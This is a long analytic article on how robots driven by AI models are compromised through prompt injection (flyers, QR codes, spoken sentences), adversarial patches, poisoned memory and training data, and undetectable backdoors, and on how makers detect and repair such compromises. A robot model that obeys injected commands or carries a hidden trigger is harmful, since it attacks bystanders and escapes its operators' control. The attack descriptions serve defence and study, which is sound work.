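VicOne's chief executive explained that a language model may treat any text that reads like a command as a real one, even if it is printed on a flyer. This is called prompt injection. The explanation is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't establish it. VicOne had already taught the dog to attack, and the flyer may have hidden part of the picture that normally led to the heart. A flyer with unrelated text might have changed the dog's response too, and the account of the demonstration doesn't mention testing one. VicOne also has a commercial interest in the explanation because it sells robot security.

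Academic research better supports the general idea. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes a study, led by its professors Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie, in which misleading text in a robot's surroundings took over its decisions. The team also tested the attack on a small robotic car. The study's abstract, which Schneier quotes in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, describes a systematic search for the wording, so an attacker can use a computer to find a sign that works instead of guessing what a robot might obey.

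In August 2026 a team called BT6 demonstrated a similar attack on Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot at Black Hat, a large security conference. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that BT6 used only the robot's own camera and microphone. The team didn't break into the controller, steal a password or change the firmware. Versions 1.6 and 2.0 of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER planning model interpreted what the robot saw and heard.

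In one demonstration, phrases spoken near the robot could make it choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, BT6 showed it a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. BT6 also found a skill named attack_people() in the Go2's firmware, but the name alone isn't enough to tell what the skill does or whether the demonstrations used it.

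Antipov gives no success rates, so the attack's reliability is unclear. BT6 also appears to have used its own combination of robot and planning model, so a Go2 straight out of the box might react differently. Even so, the robot in the demonstrations was compromised for as long as BT6 could steer it, because nobody had given the QR code authority over it.

An image without words can also deceive a robot. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a printed patch that a VLA mistakes for the robot's own arm. The model plans each movement from where it locates the arm in the camera image, so if it gets this wrong, every movement it plans starts from the wrong place. The attacker designs the patch on one model and then uses it against others without access to their weights. Across 12 such models, the average failure rate was 63.68%, at least 42 percentage points higher than with earlier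 attacks. Even a plain picture of a robot arm worked better than several earlier, specially designed patches. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports patches that work across different models, including in physical trials.

In use, such a patch may look just like a backdoor trigger. Somebody puts an object in view and the robot fails, as it did with the red mug in *FlipVLA*. An engineer can tell the two apart by showing the same object to an unaltered copy of the model. The copy works normally beside the red mug, but the patch confuses it too, because the patch exploits a weakness already present after ordinary training.

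### Input with lasting effects

The flyer and the QR code changed nothing in the robots' code or weights. But a planning model often receives its context, a record of earlier instructions, images and replies, with each new request. A printed order that enters the context can therefore influence later decisions even after the paper has left the camera's view.

BT6 divided the failures it studied into three classes, according to Antipov. In the first, an outside instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety rules. In the second, the attacker's context replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something already in its context. The robot may therefore not stop when an operator takes the QR code away and tells it to. The effect lasts until the software clears the context, which might happen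 at the next restart or much sooner.

Some AI agents also keep notes from one session to the next. *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026) lists a talk by researchers from the security company Check Point on attacks that plant text in this stored memory. The talk was about software agents, but a robot that kept such notes might have the same weakness. Suppose the kitchen arm hears a dinner guest joke that mugs belong on the floor, and stores this as the owner's preference. It could start dropping mugs a week later, with the same code and weights as before. But something in the machine would have changed, because the false note would be stored in a file, much like the false setting in the ABB arm.

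Input can even lead to a change in the code. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, researchers demonstrated such an attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid. heise's *39C3* explains that the G1 used a ChatGPT language model to turn voice commands into actions, and that the researchers got the model to execute system commands. According to CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the description of their talk, a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to lead to root access. With that access, an intruder could rewrite the robot's software without saying anything more to it. The sentence worked on a learned model, but it was so dangerous because the model could reach the operating system.

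A flaw in the Go2 allowed a more lasting attack than BT6's QR code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes how someone on the same network could send the robot a program without logging in. The robot would store the program and link it to a button on its handheld controller, and the link survived restarts. When somebody pressed the button, the program would run with root access. This attack creates a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour waits for a trigger, but the behaviour is in the code and does not come from training.

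### Where the change is and how it got there

The table sorts these attacks, and two discussed earlier for comparison, by what changed and how. "Written" means somebody put the change in directly, "learned" means training produced it, and "shown" means it came through the camera or microphone.

| Attack | What changed | How | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved setting in the ABB arm | Code or settings | Written | Until somebody corrects the file |
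| Malicious message to LeRobot | Code | Written | Until the program stops, unless the attacker installs something |
| Program linked to the Go2's button | Code | Written | Until somebody removes it |
| Sentence spoken to the G1 | Code, once the intruder uses root access | Shown, then written | Depends on what the intruder installs |
| *FlipVLA* | Weights | Written | Until the robot loads clean weights |
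| Planted recordings for smolVLA | Weights | Learned | Until somebody replaces or retrains the weights |
| VicOne's flyer and BT6's QR code | Nothing in the code or weights | Shown | While in view or in the model's context |

The contrast between recoding and drift works well when somebody writes a change into the code or when training changes the weights. It is poorly suited to *FlipVLA*, where somebody writes a change into the weights, and it doesn't cover the flyer. It also combines the question of where the change is with the question of how it got there. Asking these separately is clearer because the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

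An engineer can use the location of a change to decide which part of the robot to examine or replace, and the way it got there to judge what might bring it back. Installing clean weights would remove both the flipped bits and a backdoor that came from planted recordings. But if the maker retrained the model on the same recordings, the backdoor could return, while the flipped bits would return only if somebody flipped them again.

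A change can reach a robot in more than one step, which makes it harder to classify. Suppose an intruder trains a backdoored model at home, then breaks into the kitchen arm and replaces its weights file. Training produced the backdoor, but it entered the arm when the intruder overwrote the file, so "written" is the better label for somebody investigating the arm. If a contractor had instead trained the backdoored model for the arm's maker, the backdoor would have arrived in an ordinary update. "Learned" would then be more useful, because it would direct the investigation to the contractor's training run.

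Training could also change a robot's code. Jena and colleagues describe robots whose skills are programs written by a model. If such a robot learned to write its programs from recordings, planted recordings might lead it to write a harmful one. A person could read that program line by line, even though no person had written it. None of the attacks in the table works this way, but the two questions would still apply. The change would be in the code, and it would have got there through learning.

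How a single attack is classified can also change over time. Suppose VicOne's dog recorded its own behaviour, and the company used the recordings to train its next model. One recording would show a flyer followed by a punch. With enough recordings like that, the new model might punch at flyers with no mention of combat.

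## Telling whether a machine has been compromised

Makers of connected devices have automated the check that compares a device's files with the maker's copy, so it can run every time the device starts. The same check works on the kitchen arm's weights, but it shows only whether they match the ones the maker released, not whether the released weights were sound.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

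A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit hash, even from OpenVLA's 15 gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and a good method makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. An engineer can therefore compare hashes instead of whole files. If ABB's technicians had kept a hash of the arm's settings file, comparing it with a new hash would have shown that the file had changed when the setting was halved.

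But the engineer needs the right hash to compare with, and an intruder who can replace a file on the maker's website can often replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures solve this. The maker signs the file's hash with a private key and puts the linked public key in every device. Anyone with the public key can use it to confirm that the private key produced the signature, but not to sign anything.

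An intruder with root access could still replace the checking software with a program that always reports success. Measured start-up makes this much harder. It begins with code that an intruder can't easily change, often inside the chip itself. Each stage of start-up calculates the hash of the next stage before running it, and a security chip adds that hash to a running record $R$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, H(\text{next stage})\big)$$

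Here $H$ is the hash calculation and $\Vert$ means joining two numbers end to end. Software can extend $R$ in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. An altered operating system can't erase the evidence of the change, because the previous stage recorded the system's hash before the system ran.

Attestation is cryptographic proof that a device is running a known version of its software. The maker's server sends the arm a random number, and the security chip signs that number together with $R$. The server then compares $R$ with the value the approved software would produce. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer the arm gave before the break-in.

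All this covers what the arm loaded at startup. The malicious message to LeRobot puts code into working memory later, so it would not change $R$. Steering the arm with a printed sign would not change $R$ either.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Passing every check doesn't show that the kitchen arm will behave properly, even if the hash of its weights matches, the maker's signature is valid and the server has confirmed the attestation.

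A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the maker calculated the hash. Checking it would expose an intruder who had later edited the stored weights, as in *FlipVLA*. But the backdoor created by the contributor who planted three recordings of a dropped mug was already in the weights when the maker tested them, found no fault and signed them. The signature is therefore valid, and every arm in the fleet accepts it and installs the backdoored weights.

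If a robot keeps learning, its weights are supposed to change, so a changed hash is no longer a sign of trouble. The central computer in *Learning While Deploying* could have signed each new version so that the robots could reject weights from anyone else. But new versions came too quickly for full tests, so a signature would have shown only that the training program produced the file. A robot that trained on its own hardware would have no copy from its maker to compare its weights with, and their hash would change after every update, whether the new recordings were genuine or planted.

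A valid signature shows where a file came from and that it is intact, but not whether it is sound. Attestation is still useful because, if the maker later discovers that one version has a backdoor, it can use attestation to find out which robots are running that version.

### Corruption before signing in ordinary software

A sceptic might reply that none of this is unique to learning systems, because ordinary software can also be corrupt before anyone signs it. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, showed how in his classic lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

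Ken Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a back door whenever it compiled the program that handles logins. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations to any new compiler built from it. He could then remove the alterations from the source code. Reading the source of either program would reveal nothing wrong, yet each new compiler would pass the back door on. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

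The compromise of XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, is a real example. According to Rapid7 (2024), a contributor who had worked on the tool for several years added a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The instruction that started the malicious build was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public code repository. On the mailing list where developers discussed the discovery, Liguori (2024) remarked that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key. Someone who checked the signature on such a package could therefore have found it valid even though the program was compromised.

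The objection is right about signatures, since signed software and signed weights both depend on what happened before they were signed. They differ more in what an investigator can do afterwards.

Code review did not catch the XZ backdoor before two versions had gone out. The developer Andres Freund found it after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors, which he traced to XZ (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). People could then compare the packages with the repository, find the extra instruction and read what it did. They could also check that another version didn't contain it.

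Even Thompson's compiler leaves evidence, because the malicious instructions are in the compiled program. A published countermeasure is to compile the compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the second result with the suspect compiler. Under the right conditions the two should match exactly, so a difference means that one of them contains something the source doesn't.

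One way to check a robot's model is to train it again from the same recordings and compare the weights. This might reveal that someone swapped the weights after training, but only if the training program gives exactly the same result each time, and many don't. It would not reveal poisoned recordings, because the second model would learn the same backdoor from them.

A reviewer can inspect the training recordings, which are the closest thing a learned model has to source code. A careful person could have spotted the trigger word in the planted smolVLA recordings, but not the hidden traits in the number sequences used for subliminal learning. If the recordings look clean, the reviewer can't rely on reading the weights instead. Even a list of the changed weights might not help, because each of the two groups of flipped bits in *FlipVLA* had almost no effect alone.

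### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

If nobody can read the weights, the maker can still test what the robot does. Suppose a trigger is present in a fraction $p$ of scenes. The chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If the trigger appears in one scene in 100,000, then 10,000 tests miss it with a probability of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the maker needs

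$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \approx 300{,}000 \text{ tests}$$

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a phone-packaging run took about four minutes. At that speed, working round the clock, one robot would need 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to do 300,000 runs, and the project's 96 robots would need about nine days. By the same formula, if a robot never misbehaves in 120 trials, the maker can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 2.5% of such scenes.

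Testers may also meet the trigger without noticing it. A robot that succeeds 98.3% of the time would fail about 5,000 of the 300,000 runs for ordinary reasons, and testers would have to pick out the planted failure among them. The backdoor may also not work every time. Xu and colleagues' attack worked in 20% of triggered trials on a real robot arm, and at that rate the maker would need 1.5 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

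The attacker chooses the trigger and can make it rarer, for example by requiring two objects to appear together. If each object appears in one scene in a thousand, independently of the other, they appear together in one scene in a million. An invented word such as "!Imperio" may never come up in random tests, however many are run.

Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they deliberately try strange words and objects. They may not need the exact trigger, since unrelated words also set off some of Al Nahian and colleagues' backdoors.

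A large fleet in daily use also encounters far more scenes than any test programme. If 10,000 arms each did 50 tasks a day, they would encounter the one-in-100,000 trigger about five times a day. A maker that recorded and investigated failures might find the backdoor that way, but only after some customers had run into it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no efficient test, even one cleverer than random trials, will detect a backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

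Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a backdoor key. With it, anyone can make tiny changes to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and reverse the model's decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one. The paper has three main constructions:

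| Model with the backdoor | What the examiner can use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The model's answers to inputs of the examiner's choice | One-way functions exist |
| A network with one layer of random cosine features | All the weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| A network with one layer of random ReLU features | All the weights and the training data | Sparse PCA, and through it the planted clique problem, is hard |

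A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and digital signatures can be built from any such function. To plant the backdoor described in the top row, the attacker adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. An ordinary loan application practically never contains a valid signature, so the model works normally. An attacker with the private key can create one for any application, and the routine then controls the model's output. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model misbehaves. An examiner who can read the network may notice the signature checker but still can't find an input that triggers it.

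The construction with cosines hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. The model's answer is the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in $g_i$ and $x$. An untampered program draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the $w_i$. The attacker runs the same program on the same data but rigs the draws so that, for a secret key $k$, every $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half.

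Adding $k$ to the input then shifts the angle in each cosine by 180°, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, the cosine of 36° is 0.81, and the cosine of 216° is −0.81. The sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, and the model gives the opposite answer. To detect the rigging, an examiner would have to notice the pattern along one secret direction among a great many. An efficient way to do this would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

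These theorems cover small, unusual models with yes-or-no answers. The two constructions that hide the backdoor from someone reading the weights leave the first layer random, whereas developers train nearly all of a VLA at some stage. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of the work a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors could survive further training. The theorems therefore don't show that anyone can hide a perfect backdoor in a kitchen arm. But if their assumptions hold, no detector can efficiently find every backdoor in every model.

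The attacker in these constructions also controls the training, or at least its random numbers. A contributor who only supplies recordings is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the training program can learn the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on the poisoned data. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

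Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two kinds of secret-key rule. When the key was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the key was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The result is encouraging, but the defender needs examples that contain the trigger and may have none before the first incident. The argument also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

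### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved any of the assumptions that Goldwasser and colleagues used, and another assumption about hard problems failed in October 2026. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said roughly that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this does not establish that P equals NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. If P did equal NP, one-way functions could not exist, but their existence remains a reasonable assumption.

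On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. The theorem still holds because it requires only one sound one-way function, not any particular scheme in use today. Signature checks on real devices are more exposed, since a valid signature proves little if somebody else can forge it.

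The two companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that some systems have begun using one of these standards, ML-DSA, to sign software.

The lattice assumption also came into question in November, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find a very short step between two of them. Ryan explains that the attack exploits algebraic structure that only some lattices have. The backdoor with cosines relies on lattices without that structure. For these, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers,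 reports no better attack and says that other findings strengthen the theory behind them. Even on the structured lattices in the post-quantum standards, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations.

The planted clique problem also still looks hard. A coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a group of $n$ are friends, then someone secretly makes $k$ of them all friends with one another. The task is to find those $k$ people. Efficient methods exist when $k$ is around $\sqrt{n}$ or larger. For much smaller hidden groups, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) says that decades of work have produced no efficient method.

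None of the three assumptions had therefore been disproved by early December 2026. If the lattice or clique assumption turned out to be false, the undetectability proof that depends on it would fail, which would be good news for anyone checking a model. But if one-way functions turned out not to exist, secure digital signatures would also be impossible.

### Scanning a model for backdoors before use

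Most known attacks are far less well hidden than the theorems allow, and researchers have become fairly good at finding some of them. Much of this work is on language models. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft scanner, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

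These are good results for backdoors that always produce the same output. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in six would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 13. A VLA with seven billion weights is within the scanner's size range, but it outputs movements rather than a fixed phrase, so the figures may not apply to it.

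Finding prompts that resemble the trigger can also help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that does this. For a model whose trigger was "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of the top results set off the backdoor, so ordinary tests with the same prompts would have found nothing, but a person could have guessed from them where to look next.

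Other detectors monitor a model's replies while it is in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but on only one backdoored model.

### Watching a robot model while it works

*TMT* (2026), a detector that runs alongside a VLA, appears to have the strongest published results for robots on unfamiliar tasks. It needs access to the model's internal numbers and recordings of runs without a trigger, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model or a description of the trigger.

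*TMT* makes two measurements each time the model plans a chunk of movements. One is how far the numbers entering the main part of the model differ from those in clean runs. The other concerns the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation. A small additional network $g$ predicts how a layer will change the numbers, and the detector measures how wrong the prediction is. In simplified form, the score is

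$$s = \lVert g(H_\ell) - \Delta_\ell \rVert^2$$

where $H_\ell$ stands for the numbers entering layer $\ell$ and $\Delta_\ell$ for the change the layer actually makes. An alarm goes off if either measurement exceeds a limit set from clean runs.

The team fitted *TMT* and ten other detectors on three simulated tasks and tested them on seven others, against three attacks. *BadVLA* makes the robot fail, Xu and colleagues' attack opens its gripper, and GoBA uses a box as a trigger to make the robot pursue a goal the attacker chose. The table shows the share of triggered runs that four of the detectors caught, followed by the share of clean runs in which they raised a false alarm.

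| Detector | *BadVLA* | GoBA | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | 100% / 0.57% | 83.4% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA, made for robot models | 100% / 0.57% | 18% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser, adapted from robot planning | 100% / 4% | 15.1% / 0.29% | 22.8% / 0% |
| STRIP, adapted from image classifiers | 22.6% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 0.8% / 2% |

Senseless flailing is easy to catch, and three of these detectors caught most or all of it. GoBA is harder to catch because each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong. Detection also depends heavily on whether the detector was fitted on clean runs of the same task. When the team fitted *TMT* on clean runs of all the tasks, it caught 95.4% of GoBA runs, with 0.6% false alarms, and all the runs in which the gripper opened.

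The team also tried GoBA on a real arm with two unfamiliar tasks. *TMT* caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms, but so did RND, a much older general method for spotting unusual data. That test may have been easier. The paper calls its simulated comparison "post-hoc", so the team may have chosen some of its details after seeing results.

In a kitchen, false alarms would probably lead the owner to switch the detector off. If the arm did 30 tasks a day, the detector would raise a false alarm about every six days at the lowest non-zero rate in *TMT*'s row, and two or three times a day at the highest. If the trigger appeared in one task in 100,000, even the lower rate would mean roughly 570 false alarms for each real one.

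An alarm can also come too late. When *TMT* detected the gripper attack on unfamiliar tasks, it did so an average of 5.68 planning steps after the trigger appeared. Each step covers a series of movements, so the robot may have dropped what it was holding by then.

The measurement that accounted for most of the detections on those tasks watches a layer that *TMT* chooses after catching the backdoor in action once, on a familiar task. Without such an incident, *TMT* would have to rely mainly on the other measurement, which caught only 15.2% of the gripper runs on unfamiliar tasks.

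Another approach is to remove the trigger from what the robot sees. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bera, a method that looks for parts of the camera image that get abnormal attention inside the model, masks them and reconstructs the image without them. The paper reports that Bera greatly reduces the success of attacks on several robot platforms. Because Bera works on images, it would presumably not stop an attack triggered by the arm's starting position, such as Guo and colleagues'.

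## Restoring a compromised machine

A technician can repair a recoded robot without understanding what the intruder wrote, by erasing the robot's software and installing a copy known to be good. The same approach works for a poisoned model if its maker still has weights from before the poisoning and knows which ones they are.

### Repairing a recoded robot

If an intruder has gained root access to the kitchen arm and altered its software, a technician first has to isolate the arm so that the intruder can't send it commands and it can't infect other robots. Turning off Wi-Fi may not be enough, since the attacks on Unitree's robots spread over Bluetooth. The robot also has to be somewhere safe when it stops. Cutting the power to a window-cleaning robot, for example, could release its suction while it is still on the glass.

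Before erasing anything, the technician should copy the arm's storage, because the copy may show how the intruder got in. The technician should then reinstall the firmware, the operating system, the other programs and the weights from signed copies, rather than rely on an ordinary update, which can leave existing files in place. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Siemens IoT2050 Flaw to Plant Remote Command Backdoors* (2026) describes attackers using a flaw in a small industrial computer to install backdoors that let them run commands. An update that only closed the flaw might leave those backdoors working.

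Settings can be harder to restore than code. Each industrial arm's calibration data is specific to its own joints, so the manufacturer has no single copy that works for every arm. A technician needs a backup from before the break-in or has to measure the joints again. If someone reinstalled the ABB arm's software and then loaded a backup that contained the halved setting, the arm would still stray from its path.

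The intruder may also have copied the robot's passwords and keys and could use them to return after the repair. Replacing them on one robot is not always enough. Every Hookii lawnmower contained the same login details, so the company would have to change them on all its mowers and on its server.

The maker then has to fix the flaw before reconnecting the arm, and check the rest of the fleet. Attestation can show which robots are running altered software, but the maker needs the server's records to find robots that an intruder only sent commands to.

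A fleet may have to stop work while its machines are restored. *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) covers one attack. The drones' manufacturer confirmed that the attack had disrupted its operations, and reports pointed to a malicious software update. If those reports are right, the manufacturer must secure its update service before it can safely send a repair through it.

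### Blocked updates and permanent flaws

The program that installs updates usually runs on the robot's operating system. An intruder with root access can alter this program to discard new firmware and report that the installation succeeded. Attestation could expose the false report, because the security chip's record would still match the old software. The technician would then have to install the firmware from outside the compromised system, perhaps by starting the arm from a separate storage device. If the arm doesn't allow this, the technician may have to replace its computer, which is practical for one arm but not for tens of thousands in people's homes.

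Some start-up code is built into a chip, and nobody can change it after the chip leaves the factory. A flaw in this code lasts as long as the chip. The same problem arises if the chip permanently stores the maker's public key and someone steals the matching private key, because the robot will then accept firmware signed by the thief. The maker can try to block the attacker's route to the flaw, for example by disabling a radio, or it can replace the part. A flaw that attackers can exploit only by opening the robot's case may be tolerable, but one they can exploit over the internet may justify a recall.

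Reinstalling the maker's firmware also requires trusting the maker. In November 2026 Google disrupted a network of more than 1.3 million compromised Android devices. According to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026), Google linked the backdoor in the devices' firmware to the manufacturer Videostrong and said that Videostrong had sold access to criminals. If so, an owner who restored the factory firmware could reinstall the backdoor too.

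### Returning to earlier weights

The quickest repair for a poisoned or drifted model is to reinstall an earlier version of its weights. Old versions are easy to store, since a thousand copies of a model the size of OpenVLA would take up about 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. But the maker has to know when the corruption began in order to choose a version from before it.

If the maker knows a backdoor's trigger, it can test the stored versions. Suppose there are a thousand, and the backdoor has been present in every version since it first appeared. The maker tests the middle one to find out which half contains the change, then tests the middle of that half, and so on. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, about ten rounds are enough. If the maker doesn't know the trigger, all the old versions may seem normal, and it has to rely on the date the suspect recordings arrived.

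Drift is easier to date, but the last version that passed a test is not necessarily clean. The delivery robot's nightly test allowed a tolerance of 5 cm, so the last version to pass might already have been driving past people 4 cm too close. Restoring the version the maker originally approved would be safer.

Restoring the earlier version also discards whatever the robot has learned since. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, for example, would lose their improvement at packaging phones. The maker could retrain the old version, but reusing the same recordings could bring the backdoor back. Recordings that the robots made while running the corrupted weights are also suspect, because they show the corrupted model's behaviour.

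A developer who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it has no clean earlier version to restore, because the model was already corrupted when they downloaded it.

### Retraining from checked data

Retraining a model without the planted recordings removes their influence completely, provided the retraining starts from a clean model. The maker needs to know which recordings to leave out, but not what the trigger is.

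Missing even one planted recording can matter. If somebody had found and removed two of the three in Bühler and Schutera's experiment and then retrained the model, the result might have resembled their model trained with one planted recording, which rarely placed the brick when the instruction contained the trigger word. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining is the ideal way to remove data for privacy reasons, but that after poisoning, any planted data left behind can put the backdoor into the new model.

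One solution is to discard more data than necessary. The contributor in the kitchen-arm example sent 100 normal recordings and three planted ones. If the maker knows who sent each recording, it can remove all 103 without identifying the planted ones.

The cost of restoring the machine depends on how much training the maker has to repeat. Repeating a fine-tuning run on a few hundred recordings is cheap. OpenVLA's original training took 14 days on 64 data-centre graphics cards, or about 21,500 card-hours, which would cost about $43,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per card-hour. Checking the data could easily cost more. At 30 seconds for each of the 970,000 recorded episodes, it would take one full-time employee about 8,100 hours, or more than four years. The employee could also miss recordings that look normal but pass on a hidden trait.

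Even this would not fully retrain the model. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, a language model whose training text Meta has not published. A robot maker can't check that text or repeat the training, so it would have to trust Llama 2 or replace it with another model.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Checking every recording is less daunting if a program can say where to look first. One method uses the gradient, the set of nudges to the weights that the training program calculates for each example. Suppose $g(z)$ is the gradient for a training example $z$, and $g(f)$ is the gradient for an example $f$ of the faulty behaviour. The score

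$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g(f) \rangle$$

is high when the two point in similar directions, which suggests that training on $z$ pushed the model towards the fault.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made a simplified version of this calculation fast enough to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics cards. To test it on emergent misalignment, they compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code to see whether the insecure ones had gradients closer to those of the harmful answers that the misaligned models later gave. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

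The better figure is still too low to pick out a few planted examples. If the method did equally well on a handful of planted examples among 939,343, about 127,000 harmless ones would, on average, rank above each planted one. But a maker that can do without some of its data doesn't need such precision. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a large dataset that scored as most similar to unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were less vulnerable to a standard attack on their safety training and largely kept their abilities.

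Another method starts from a single incident. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study models that complete computer code. After a user reports malicious code, a language model describes what makes it unsafe. A search then finds similar code in the training data, and the language model checks whether each result has the same unsafe behaviour. In most tests, the method had to find 20 planted files among 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues report consistently high accuracy across ten attacks.

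This method needs the stored training data, and it assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning. It also works only if the planted data resembles the fault. It might find recordings of dropped mugs after a robot arm drops a mug, but it would miss the number sequences that gave language models a preference for wolves, because those sequences don't resemble the preference.

Researchers have started to trace robots' behaviour to their training data too. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributes to a robot's later success or failure. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pattern inside a robot model that appears when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used the pattern to find similar moments in a large robot dataset, then trained a model without them. That model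 still completed an ordinary pick-and-place task every time. These methods were built to explain ordinary behaviour, and finding planted recordings that somebody was trying to hide would be a harder test.

In some fleets, each robot trains on its own recordings and sends only weight changes to a central server. The server has no recordings to search, but the maker can look for the robot that sent harmful changes. The method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) uses copies of the shared model and the robots' changes saved at intervals during training, so a maker has to start saving them before it knows of any attack. If 96 robots each sent changes to every weight in a model the size of OpenVLA, storing one round of changes would take about 1.4 terabytes.

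### Fine-tuning on clean data

A maker that can't find the bad recordings might try fine-tuning the model on good ones. The maker doesn't need to know when or how the corruption began, and the method works well against some kinds of drift. If the delivery robot has settled at 0.92 m and then learns only from genuine recordings that average 1.0 m, each one closes 1% of the remaining gap on average, so the gap falls from 8 cm to 1 cm after about 207 recordings. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also suppressed emergent misalignment in one of OpenAI's tests.

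Fine-tuning on clean recordings may not remove a backdoor. The recordings don't contain its trigger, so the hidden behaviour causes no errors for the training program to correct. The backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to alter the weights it depends on.

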